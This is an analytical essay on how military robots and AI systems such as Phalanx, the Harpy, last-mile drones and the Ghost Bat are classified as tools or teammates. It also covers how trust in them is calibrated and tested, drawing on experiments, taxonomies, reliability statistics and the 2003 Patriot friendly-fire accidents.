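People who disagree about whether a machine is a teammate often mix up three roles. Designers intend a role when they decide what the machine can do and how it communicates. An army assigns a role through its doctrine when it decides who gives the machine orders, what the machine may do without approval, and who is responsible for it. Operators perceive a role when they work with the machine.

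Bomb-disposal robots show how far a machine's intended role can differ from the way soldiers treat it. Engineers built them and armies issued them as remote-controlled tools, and they would fail most of the tests in the table. Yet Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, recalls press reports from 2009 of one soldier who tearfully brought his robot in for repair, asking whether the shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one.

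The opposite could happen with a Ghost Bat. Boeing might give it software that proposes plans, and an air force might write it into doctrine as a partner, but a pilot who finds its proposals distracting could switch them off and use it only to carry missiles. "Teammate" would then describe the role Boeing intended and the air force assigned, but not how the pilot used the aircraft.

### Two experiments on how people see the machine

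Psychologists tried to influence how people perceived a robot's role in a simulation with 118 students at an American university. Each student played a soldier who travels with a robot ahead of a motorcade to look for threats. The students never saw the robot, but at each of 24 street scenes it sent a text message judging the place safe or threatening. For half the students, the messages cited physical evidence, such as chemicals or the X-ray outline of a weapon. For the other half, they cited signs of people's state of mind, such as body posture or agitated speech. The researchers expected physical evidence to make the robot seem like an advanced tool and psychological evidence to make it seem more like a human teammate.

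Average trust was similar in the two groups, at about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust depended most on whether the robot's assessment fitted the scene. It was around 4 when the assessment fitted and around 2.5 when it did not, for example when the robot classified a street full of broken windows and angry people as safe.

Before the task, the students rated their confidence in robots that make psychological judgements. In the group that received psychological messages, this confidence had a correlation of 0.42 with trust in the robot, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the other group, there was almost no correlation (−0.10). People's existing beliefs apparently matter more to their trust when a robot reports psychological judgements than when it reports sensor readings.

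It is less clear that this has to do with teammates. A lie detector also makes a psychological judgement, and nobody thinks of it as a partner. The messages had only a modest effect on how the students saw the robot. The two groups gave average ratings of 3.24 and 2.81 out of 5 for how psychological its judgements were. In both groups, the robot delivered verdicts but did nothing else a teammate would do. The students never learned whether the robot had been right, so the experiment can't show which of them trusted it too much.

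Gall and Stanton changed the machine's appearance and rank instead. They recruited 32 people through Facebook, 31 of whom finished, to play a simple air-traffic game. An artificial teammate recommended routes past enemy fire. The teammate had either a human face and a spoken greeting or a machine-like picture and no voice. Its rank was one, two or three stars, while every participant had two. Each person played 24 rounds of up to 40 seconds and rated after each round how much the teammate was to blame for the team's performance. The researchers counted an accepted recommendation as trust.

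All six teammates gave advice with the same error rates, but the odds that people accepted a recommendation were about 1.5 times as high with the human-like teammates as with the machine-like ones, and 1.56 times as high with one-star teammates as with three-star ones. People blamed the three-star human-like teammate more than the one-star version, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale and by 0.92 points in difficult rounds.

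The results on rank are shaky. After each round, participants rated whether their teammate had been a leader or a follower, and their answers hardly varied with the number of stars. Gall and Stanton advise caution about rank for this reason. Some participants mentioned the stars in their comments, but the stars don't seem to have made participants see the machine as a superior. The statistics may also overstate the certainty of the results on trust, because the analysis covered 8,195 decisions by only 31 people, about 264 each, and as described it doesn't appear to account for similarities among each person's decisions.

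The effect of human likeness is more believable, though the study can't separate the effect of the face from that of the voice. If the effect is real, a designer could make people follow a machine's advice more often without improving the advice. That is a reason for an army to be careful about giving its robots faces.

### Arguments over the label

The best practical argument for calling machines teammates is that it changes how people prepare. An army that regards a robot as a teammate is more likely to have soldiers practise with it, learn its weaknesses and agree in advance who does what. Wood also thinks it risky, perhaps negligent, to treat an opaque and sometimes unpredictable system as something one simply uses. He wants people to view such systems as collaborators and take appropriate care, though he doesn't claim that the systems really are agents.

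But people can be careful with tools. A soldier who handles old explosives trains for the chance that they may behave unpredictably, without thinking of them as colleagues. A defender of the label could reply that drones, unlike explosives, make choices, so a person supervising one has to anticipate decisions as well as accidents. That seems right, but it is a better argument for thorough training than for any particular word.

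Critics can object that the label "teammate" inflates expectations. People expect a teammate to notice when something is wrong and say so. If a driver in a convoy believes the truck behind him would warn him about a blocked road, he may stop checking, even though the truck's software only follows his tail lights. Explaining the machine's limits in training would help, but the soldier would still have to remember under fire that his "teammate" lacks abilities the word implies.

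Calling a machine a teammate may also blur responsibility. A commander could say that the team made a mistake, as if the machine shared the blame. Some evidence suggests that wording affects how readily people judge a machine morally. Gall and Stanton describe a 2019 study by Malle and colleagues in which 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI agent that faced a military dilemma, but only 51 percent about an autonomous drone. An army that starts calling its drones "partners" might make them easier to blame.

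The law and the Pentagon's principles keep people responsible whatever the machine is called, as a supporter of teaming can point out. This helps determine whom to prosecute after an accident, but does less to address the risk that an operator may check less carefully beforehand because he thinks a partner shares the job. That risk may also depend on the machine's role, and may be greater when the machine is a supervisor than when it is a peer. In an experiment by Hinds and colleagues that Gall and Stanton cite, people felt more responsible when working with robot subordinates or peers than with robot supervisors.

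On balance, it seems better to reserve "teammate" for machines that pass the tests, and even then to name the responsible person separately. "Human-machine teaming" can still describe how people and machines divide the work, since that use doesn't imply anything about what the machine is.

### Handlers and working dogs

Wood suggests a compromise between the two roles, which is to treat people who work with opaque or autonomous systems as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. Long training can make a dog reliable, although nobody can see its reasoning and it may still disobey. Its handler knows its habits, decides when to let it off the leash, and is responsible for what it does then.

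Wood thinks other comparisons fit less well. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but that brings in other moral problems and suggests too much unpredictability. Others compare a person and a machine working as one to a centaur, which is half human and half horse. This comparison hides that the machine may do something the person didn't intend.

Under the proposal, an army would bring in handlers while developers were still training the system. They would learn what data it trained on, see its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, a handler who thought the risk to civilians too high would have to halt the strike, even if an officer had ordered the task. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Most of this is good advice whether or not one accepts the comparison with dogs.

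Wood acknowledges limits to the analogy with dogs. A frightened dog bites one person, whereas a fault in networked software can appear in many machines at once, and a machine's mistake is more likely to reveal a fault in the whole system. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, while software fails because of programming errors, bad training data or enemy interference, so a handler has to look for different warning signs. Wood also doubts that an AI system could be sincere with its handler, as a dog can.

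Handlers can also become too attached to their machines. An army wants them to know the machines well but to sacrifice the machines when necessary, and the soldier who ran under fire for a robot put its safety first. Wood suggests that a handler could stay with the same AI program while it moves between replaceable bodies, but accepts that the balance will remain a problem.

Two other differences seem at least as serious. Unlike a dog's character, a machine's behaviour can change overnight with a software update, in ways its handler has never seen. With updates as quick as West and colleagues want, a handler's instincts might be based on last week's version. The handler would need time with each new version, so quick updates would lose some of the speed that makes them attractive.

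The other difference is that a dog handler usually works with one dog, whereas Milani's soldiers would supervise several robots or whole teams of them. The robots might share the same software, so that knowing one helps with the rest. But a handler can't watch 20 machines for small signs of trouble, even if he is held responsible for what they do. Wood's proposal makes it clear whom to blame, but that is fair only if the army also limits how many machines each handler supervises.

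## Real systems placed on all three distinctions, and rival ways to sort them

Real systems are harder to label than invented examples such as the scouting robot, because armies keep details secret, manufacturers exaggerate, and one machine may have several modes. The labels below are the most defensible ones for nine real systems.

| System | Effect | Software | Role | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
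| Phalanx, a US gun that defends ships | Kinetic | Rules-based | Tool | Current software may differ from the published description |
| Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar drone | Kinetic | Rules-based | Tool | Nobody directs it after launch |
| Hermes 900, an Israeli surveillance drone | Non-kinetic | Probably rules-based flight control | Tool | Unsourced; an armed mission would make it kinetic |
| Guardium-LS, an Israeli supply vehicle | Non-kinetic | Probably rules-based | Tool | Unsourced |
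| Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile | Kinetic | Learned target recognition, probably with written rules for the rest | Tool | The training claim comes from the procurement agency |
| Ukrainian drone with last-mile targeting | Kinetic | Probably a learned tracker | Tool | The advertised claims don't specify the software |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat | Kinetic when armed | Probably hybrid | Tool in public tests, teammate by design | Boeing has published little about its decisions |
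| Lavender | Non-kinetic | Machine learning | Tool | The Israeli military denies that it predicts who is a militant |
| Language-model planning assistant | Non-kinetic | Learned model inside written code | Tool, with reservations | It is a type of software, not one product |

The labels for the Hermes 900 and the Guardium-LS are the least certain because they come from general knowledge rather than a cited source.

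The planning assistant doesn't fit well as either a tool or a teammate. It drafts plans, so it clearly has some share in setting them, which a tool does not. It isn't a teammate either unless it also adapts to the staff and takes initiative. "Tool" is the closer label as long as an officer requests each draft and decides what to do with it. Ask Sage, a platform that Wood and colleagues describe, comes fairly close to such an assistant. It offers US government staff language models and agents for coding, acquisition, compliance, data analysis and automation, but planning an operation would go beyond these uses.

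### Phalanx

Phalanx shoots at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its radar tracks an object while its software checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit. If several objects meet all three conditions, guns of this type generally fire first at the most imminent threat.

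Suppose the limits are 150 and 1,000 metres per second (the real ones are not given). A helicopter coming in to land at 50 metres per second passes the first two checks but fails the third, so the gun does not fire at it. The gun also would not fire at a missile travelling at 1,200. The crew can adjust the limits by hand, and if they reduce the lower one to 40 to catch slow drones, the helicopter passes all three checks. Guns of this type seldom have equipment that queries an aircraft to check whether it is friendly, so the crew has to protect the helicopter another way, such as by marking its flight path as a zone where the gun may not fire.

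Phalanx is kinetic because it fires bullets, and rules-based because people wrote the checks it applies. It is a tool because the crew alone decides how to defend the ship, when to activate the gun and whether to stop it. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that such guns normally fire under human supervision without waiting for approval, because they are the last line of defence. On a crewed ship, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon by the US definition, but not a RAS.

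The gun has the same labels on land as at sea, but the danger it poses is different. The sea version can also fire at fast attack boats, while the land version, Centurion C-RAM, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen think this is mainly because hitting the wrong target or firing stray rounds is a bigger risk on land.

### Harpy

Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it used decoy drones and radar-seeking missiles very successfully against air defences. Before launch, people choose the area where the Harpy may attack. It flies there by GPS coordinates or along a set route, switches on a seeker that detects radar signals, and dives at a radar it finds. Weapons of this family can also follow a written order of priority, attacking a secondary target if they can't find the preferred one.

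The Harpy is clearly kinetic, and it follows written rules. The label "tool" fits less clearly because nobody directs the weapon in flight, but it still seems right, since people direct the Harpy through the settings they choose beforehand. The plan people wrote also covers moving on to a secondary target, though this might look like the weapon adjusting the plan.

Two upgrades, the Harop and the Harpy NG, also have a mode for targets such as armoured vehicles. In this mode, they search with cameras and heat sensors while an operator watches and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this "human-in-the-loop", but in Scharre's terms a person who supervises and can intervene is on the loop. Azerbaijan reportedly used this mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, when its Harops hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

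The chance to abort is probably the most important difference between the Harpy and the Harop for anyone near the target. But it changes none of the three labels, so a description of either weapon also needs to state its level of autonomy.

### A drone that loses its pilot

Many small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link that Russian jamming can cut. Wood and colleagues describe modules sold by Ukrainian firms that are meant to complete the attack if the link is lost. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, claims that its "Last Mile module" keeps targeting precise when communication is lost or the target is moving.

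Suppose jamming freezes a pilot's video after she has marked a truck on her screen. The drone is 300 metres from the truck and flying at 20 metres per second, so it will fly for another 15 seconds without her. How the jamming affects the drone's classification depends on how much she had done before the video froze.

| Situation | Who picks the target? | Who steers? | Who can call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
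| The link works | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| The link fails after she marks the truck | Pilot | Drone | Nobody |
| The link fails before she marks anything, and the drone may search | Drone | Drone | Nobody |

The drone is kinetic in all three situations, but its software label may change in flight. While the link works, the pilot recognises the truck and the software may only keep the drone steady, which written rules can do. Once the link fails, the tracker's output determines where the drone goes. If the tracker is a trained network, the label changes from rules-based to learned. The label stays rules-based if an engineer wrote the tracker by hand, for instance to search each new frame for the patch most like the one in the last frame.

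The drone's human-machine role changes more clearly. The pilot goes from being in the loop to being out of it, and the drone goes from being remotely controlled to finishing its task alone. Even with nobody at the controls, it is still a tool rather than a teammate, because it has stopped communicating and is only carrying out the pilot's last instruction.

Whether the drone becomes an autonomous weapon depends on who selected the target. In the second situation the pilot did, so the drone works like a guided missile that follows its assigned target. In the third situation the drone selects the target itself. Like the Altius, a drone with that search function arguably meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon even while a person chooses every target. Wood and colleagues say that such drones often won't be properly autonomous in use but will retain the capability.

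The boundary between following a target and selecting one is also less firm than the table implies. If the truck passes behind a barn and a civilian van comes out on the other side, the tracker may follow the van instead. The drone has then, in effect, selected a new target without authorization. The pilot's commander decides beforehand whether to allow attacks without a link, but enemy jamming determines when one happens.

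### Eight cells, four of them well filled

Three two-way distinctions produce eight combinations, and the nine systems are spread unevenly among them.

| | Rules-based | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic tool | Phalanx, Harpy | Cheongeom, probably the last-mile drone after jamming |
| Non-kinetic tool | Probably Hermes 900 and Guardium-LS | Lavender, planning assistant |
| Kinetic teammate | No clear case | Ghost Bat, if it comes to work as intended |
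| Non-kinetic teammate | No clear case | No clear case |

Rules-based tools are the oldest group. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, and the oldest model still in use dated from 1957. In 2017, much of what manufacturers called autonomous navigation in unarmed machines meant following coordinates that a person had typed in. More machine-learning tools have appeared since then, first in software that sorts information and more recently in weapons.

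The teammate cells are nearly empty partly because the tests for a teammate are strict. Boulanin and Verbruggen defined human-machine teaming more loosely, as a machine working independently alongside people on a mission. Their examples included a robot that follows a soldier wearing a radio beacon, and an aircraft that flies in formation and releases a weapon when a pilot orders it. Both can run on written rules, so the looser definition would fill both empty rules-based cells. The robot fails the stricter tests because, although it adapts its movement to the soldier, it shows no initiative and can't discuss what it will do next.

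Communication was another obstacle. In 2017, aircraft and robots understood spoken orders only for simple or non-critical functions. Language models have removed much of that difficulty, so the next combination to gain a real example may well be the non-kinetic, learned teammate. A planning agent that detected a blocked road, warned the staff and revised the supply plan without a request would nearly qualify, but there would still have to be evidence that it adapts to the people it works with.

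Although no label logically implies another, the three distinctions are probably related in practice. Recognising tanks in pictures almost requires machine learning. A rules-based teammate is conceivable, but its engineers would have to foresee most of what a squad might do. Nine hand-picked systems aren't enough to measure how strong these connections are. Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset of 381 systems includes 195 unarmed systems, 175 armed ones and 11 that are unclear, but these totals don't separate rules-based from learned software, and "armed" doesn't mean quite the same as "kinetic".

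Some cells are also too broad to be very informative. Lavender shares a cell with PANDA, a US Air Force program that predicts when aircraft need maintenance, and GAMECHANGER, which searches the Pentagon's policy documents, because all three are non-kinetic, learned tools.

### How a system changes cells

A software update can change one of a system's labels without changing its hardware. If a navy replaced Phalanx's three checks with a classifier trained on old radar tracks, the gun would move from the rules-based column to the learned column. Software that proposed plans could move the Ghost Bat from tool towards teammate.

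A new mission can do the same without any update. A Hermes 900 is non-kinetic while it watches a road and kinetic if it drops a bomb. The PackBot, an American ground robot, can carry a sensor that locates snipers and reports their direction and range to soldiers, with a claimed accuracy of 94 percent. If an army connected the sensor to a gun, the same detection software would be part of a kinetic system, and an error could kill someone instead of making a soldier look the wrong way.

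A change of cell is a poor measure of how much a system has changed. Replacing the Guardium-LS's route planner with a learned one would move it to another cell, even if it still drove the same road at the same speed, but letting it leave the road and cross a village would not change its cell. A label is most useful when it includes a software version and a mission, as in "Hermes 900, surveillance, March release".

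### Four other schemes

Boulanin and Verbruggen, writing for SIPRI, sort autonomous functions rather than whole systems. The five functions are mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or troops) and health management (such as refuelling or detecting faults).

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, produced a checklist for the US Navy at its research centre, CNA. They collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, ranging from the writings of campaigners against autonomous weapons to military targeting doctrine. They removed duplicates and anything that wasn't testable or wasn't a legal or ethical matter, which left 565 questions in 13 groups they call dimensions. One question is whether the system can tell its operator about a malfunction. If the answer is no, someone has to reduce the risk or accept it,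 but the system isn't disqualified.

Wheeler (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy*, presents a model from Australia's defence science organisation for forecasting how new technology will affect autonomous systems. Its four factors are the system's technical abilities, the mission, the context, and people's trust in the system. Each factor has a list of elements. The list for context, for example, includes poor visibility and radio interference.

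Wood and colleagues list applications under the main headings of decision support, autonomous targeting, process optimisation and military bureaucracy, with subdivisions such as target recommendation and swarms. They call this a "loose enumerative taxonomy" and decline to offer a complete one because there are so many systems and their uses overlap. They intend the list to show that an objection to one kind of military AI may not apply to another.

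These schemes classify the nine systems quite differently. Every CNA dimension and every Wheeler factor could apply to each system, so each of those two columns lists only the one that seems most pressing.

| System | SIPRI function | CNA dimension | Four-factor model | List of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Targeting | Degree of autonomy | Mission: time limits | Autonomous targeting, but without learning |
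| Harpy | Mobility, targeting | Mission duration and extent | Context: enemy countermeasures | Limited autonomy |
| Hermes 900 | Mobility, perhaps intelligence | Civil and natural rights | Context: visibility | Intelligence, if it analyses its pictures |
| Guardium-LS | Mobility | Adequacy of testing | Context: changing surroundings | No clear place |
| Cheongeom | Mobility, targeting | Adequacy of testing | System: sensing and learning | Limited autonomy |
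| Last-mile drone | Mobility, targeting | Command and control | Context: radio interference | Limited autonomy |
| Ghost Bat | Mobility, interoperability, perhaps targeting | Human-machine teaming | Mission: cooperation | Full mission autonomy |
| Lavender | Intelligence or targeting | Civil and natural rights | Trust: predictability | Target recommendation |
| Planning assistant | No clear place | Human-machine teaming | Trust: predictability | Decision support or bureaucracy |

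### Overlaps and gaps

The classes in a good classification normally exclude one another and together cover every case. The SIPRI functions don't exclude one another and aren't meant to. Of the 381 systems in the dataset, 277 have autonomous mobility, 154 targeting, 56 intelligence, 55 interoperability and 42 health management. That makes 584 labels, or about 1.5 per system. This kind of overlap is harmless, because a single system such as the Harpy can both navigate and find targets.

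Grouping different machines under one function is a bigger problem. Of the 154 systems with a targeting function, 49 can attack without a person's direct involvement. Another 50 only help an operator who decides whether to fire, and 31 give such help but it is unclear whether they can also fire by themselves. Of the remaining 24, 23 are unarmed and one has unknown status. A surveillance drone that recognises ships therefore has the same label as Phalanx. Boulanin and Verbruggen separate these cases in their discussion, but a reader couldn't tell them apart from the label "targeting" alone.

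Stumborg and colleagues initially hypothesized that their groups of concerns would be mutually exclusive and cover everything, but they report that questions about human judgement and human control appear in several dimensions. This overlap matters little in a checklist, since at worst a reviewer answers similar questions twice.

Missing a question is more serious, and this could happen with Lavender. The dimension on people and objects protected from force explicitly excludes decision aids that use no force themselves. Stumborg and colleagues put those under civil and natural rights, which covers bias but was designed largely for non-lethal uses. One of their examples of a harmful decision aid is a program that wrongly denies a sailor his pay. A reviewer who followed the headings strictly could check Lavender for bias and never reach the questions about civilians near the target. A sensible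 reviewer would ask those questions anyway, but a checklist is meant to ensure that every reviewer does.

Wood and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their list. They leave out supply to the front line for reasons of space, so the Guardium-LS has no obvious place. "Last mile" can refer to that work as well as to targeting. They also define AI as able to learn from data, yet say the Harpy fits their category of limited autonomy. The category evidently describes what a weapon does on its own, whether or not it contains AI in their sense.

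Wheeler's model has the fewest gaps because it is a set of questions about a system rather than a set of categories. It also led him to consider physical support, which the three distinctions omit. He points out that a machine that needs people to launch, recover, refuel and repair it is less autonomous than one that doesn't, even if it flies its mission alone. An army that bought such aircraft to save personnel could need more people than it expected.

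### Would two analysts choose the same labels?

One way to find out would be to have two analysts label the same systems without consulting each other. Counting how often they agree isn't enough, because they will sometimes agree by chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

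Suppose each analyst calls 50 of 100 systems kinetic, and their labels match for 92 systems. Chance would give 50 percent agreement, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.84, which is high. Now suppose each calls five of the 100 systems teammates, but only one system is on both lists. They again agree on 92 systems, the one shared teammate and the 91 that both call tools. Chance agreement is now 90.5 percent, and kappa is only about 0.16. When one category is almost empty, two analysts can agree on nearly every label but disagree about most of the systems that either puts in that category.

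The evidence for these schemes is less direct. Stumborg and colleagues asked Pentagon experts to comment on the structure and completeness of their list, and the comments sometimes conflicted. Asking for comments tests whether the list seems reasonable, but not whether two commanders would give the same answers about one drone. Wheeler criticises an earlier model of automation as hard to apply because people interpret it differently and it has no fixed scale. His own table of factors and elements also has no scale, so it seems open to the same criticism.

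Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Human Factor Analysis in Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Military Applications*, applied similar labels to 38 published studies of machines that work with people, sorting them by application, type of vehicle and level of autonomy. They intended their review method to be reproducible, but their results table gives only the number of studies in each class, not how often two readers chose the same one. The four autonomy levels have 24 entries between them, so at least 14 of the 38 studies have no level. The table also counts one study of maritime vehicles, although the researchers write that they found no paper on such vehicles with human involvement, which suggests that even a single team can find it hard to apply its categories consistently.

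Analysts would probably agree most about "kinetic", since missiles and cameras are easy to tell apart. They might have to guess the software label, because it often depends on secret information. They would probably agree least about the role label. Wood and colleagues put the Ghost Bat under full mission autonomy because its developers aim for that, while someone who judged it by its missile test would put it much lower. Analysts could remove some of this disagreement by deciding beforehand whether to label the intended role or the demonstrated one.

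### What a label predicts

A classification is useful only if knowing a system's class reveals something else about it. Wood and colleagues' loose list does well by this test, because a tester would learn more from knowing a system's application than from knowing which of the eight cells it occupies. Clearview AI's face recognition and Primer's software for analysing intercepted speech are both non-kinetic, learned tools, so they share a cell, but they are likely to fail differently. Face recognition may work worse for some ethnic groups, whereas speech software may misread a harmless local expression as suspicious. Maintenance software may learn least about the failures that matter most, because data are often lost when an aircraft crashes.

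When combined with the operating environment, the SIPRI functions help to predict which machines will be hard to build. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that autonomous movement is easier in the air and at sea, where there are few obstacles, than on land. In 2017 most ground vehicles could navigate alone only in areas that people had mapped in advance. Vision software has improved since, but the difference is still a reason to expect a ground supply vehicle to be harder to build than a surveillance drone.

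The CNA questions are more useful for looking for failures than for predicting them. Stumborg and colleagues deliberately didn't rank the questions, because their importance depends on the operation. They also found that the number of documents mentioning a concern was a bad guide to its importance. Only two mentioned the ability to recognise a surrender, which matters a great deal for a robot that guards a border but hardly at all for a missile aimed at another missile. Without a ranking, a commander with an hour to prepare has to decide which of the 565 questions to skip.

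Wheeler makes the most explicit prediction, which is that a system's autonomy or people's trust in it will fall if a task or its surroundings become more complex. For example, an uncrewed vehicle that finds its own way in good weather needs a person's help in a snowstorm. The last-mile drone seems to do the opposite, because it does more alone when jamming makes its surroundings more difficult. The prediction can still hold if "autonomy" means what a machine can do well without help, because the drone may well be worse at hitting the right truck after it loses its pilot. It fails if "autonomy" means how much the machine actually does without help. The vehicle can still get help from a person in the snowstorm, but the drone has to continue alone when it most needs a person to check the picture.

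## What each category justifies in trust

A commander decides whether to rely on a last-mile drone before jamming cuts it off from its pilot. The drone's labels can inform that decision but don't settle it. "Kinetic" helps him work out how sure he needs to be, "learned" what evidence could make him sure, and "tool" what he is relying on the drone to do.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on something that could fail them. A thing is trustworthy if it does what people depend on it to do. People can trust an untrustworthy machine or distrust a trustworthy one, so more trust is not always better. Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its performance in the current conditions warrants.

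Suppose a camera system recognises enemy vehicles correctly 98% of the time on clear days but only 60% of the time in fog. A gunner who accepts everything it reports is close to calibrated on clear days but over-relies on it in fog. If one morning of errors in fog makes him switch it off for good, he then under-relies on it on clear days.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call under-reliance "algorithm aversion", the opposite of automation bias. Automation bias can lead a guard to miss an intruder because no alarm sounded, or a gunner to fire because the screen wrongly shows a tank. Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. By their account, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

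Whether a system is kinetic affects how often it has to be right before an army should rely on it, but doesn't indicate how often it is right. An army might accept a supply truck that gets lost once in 100 trips, but probably not a gun that picks the wrong target once in 100 shots. Software like Lavender would have to meet the same standard as the gun, even though it is non-kinetic.

### Performance trust and moral trust

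Wood takes a finer division of trust from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words related to trust. The words fell into four groups: reliable and capable, which make up performance trust, and sincere and ethical, which make up moral trust. People tend to judge machines on performance, but usually judge one another on both performance and morality.

A targeting system might find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them very reliably without checking for civilians nearby. Another might strike less often because it withholds fire when civilians are present. Wood argues that rating both on one scale of trustworthiness would hide this difference. He adds that whether a system should be trusted depends on the mission, since peacekeepers could reasonably distrust a highly lethal drone that regular troops would trust.

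Restraint, like much of what people mean by an ethical machine, seems to be a kind of performance. If the task is "strike only lawful targets", a system that ignores civilians does it badly, and testers can measure how badly. Sincerity is harder to treat as performance, though testers can check part of it in a language model that explains itself. If a planning assistant reports that it checked the road database, an engineer can look in the log to see whether it did.

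Calling a machine a teammate rather than a tool encourages people to trust it morally, not just to consider its performance, whether or not that moral trust is justified. Similarly, a human face and voice seemed to increase people's trust in the machine in the air-traffic game. Wood's handler proposal avoids some of this problem by leaving moral judgement with a person.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

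Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a policy review for a British research programme, uses two dimensions of autonomy from Bradshaw and colleagues. Self-sufficiency is how much a machine can do without help. Self-directedness is how much people allow it to do without asking them. Applied to the cargo drone, the combinations look like this:

| | It must ask before each drop | It may drop without asking |
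|---|---|---|
| It often misjudges clearings | People do most of the work, and catch many of its mistakes | Over-reliance: crates land where they shouldn't |
| It judges clearings well | Under-reliance: operators spend hours approving good choices | Ability and freedom match, but a rare mistake may go unnoticed until it does harm |

Over-reliance in this sense can occur without anyone feeling too much trust. If headquarters has ordered the drone to drop without approval, the organisation is over-relying on it even if the operator has serious doubts about it. The mismatch can also appear without any change to the drone or its orders. For example, a drone that judges clearings well in daylight moves up a row in the table at night.

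A level of autonomy mostly describes how much freedom a machine has. To judge whether that freedom is justified, a commander also needs evidence of what the machine can do, and the kind of evidence needed depends partly on the machine's software.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

An engineer may be able to prove from written rules that a gun can't fire while its master switch is off. For a large image-recognition network, the engineer has to rely mainly on examining the training data and testing the network on cases it hasn't seen.

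Suppose an army wants to claim with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the system would pass any one trial with a probability of 0.999, and it would pass *n* independent trials in a row with a probability of 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers need enough trials to bring that probability down to 5 percent:

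0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that does fail once in 1,000 uses would still pass this test about one time in 20. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of failure-free trials needed. A claim of one failure in a million would therefore take about 3 million trials, while 100 successful flights show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent.

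The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Driving a truck down the same dry road 3,000 times mostly shows that it can drive down that road. If it fails once in 1,000 trips on dry roads but once in 10 in snow, and the army sends it somewhere with snow on a fifth of its trips, its overall failure rate becomes about 1 in 48. The dry-road tests were accurate, but they don't support any claim about the new place.

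Trials are a weaker guide to how reliable a system will be in combat if an enemy looks for the conditions in which it fails and then creates them. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the testers tried a different version. If an army updates a robot within 48 hours, as West and colleagues want, repeating 3,000 trials in that time would mean running more than one a minute. A simulator could do that, but the result would then depend on how well the simulator matches the battlefield.

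Rules-based systems also need these tests. Reading a system's code may show which radar tracks it will classify as missiles, but not how many friendly aircraft will produce such tracks.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two American Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq illustrate that problem. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found many contributing causes.

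The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles of this type from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

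The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story.

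The inquiry objected that the software's criteria should have been narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Testing the code against its specification would have missed this fault, because it was in the specification.

The crews also had some reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But distinguishing missiles from friendly aircraft is a different task from hitting missiles, and there was already evidence of trouble with it. Too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

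The Board also thought the largely automatic operating method, which suits heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, over 4,000 for each of the nine missiles. If the software had detected all nine and mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in five would have been real. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were up to about 2.5 million chances for a battery to misjudge a friendly flight, so even an error rate of one in a million could have led to two or three mistakes.

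On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The battery launched an interceptor at it, and near the end of its flight the interceptor's seeker searched for a target and found the F/A-18. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led a later Army study of the accidents.

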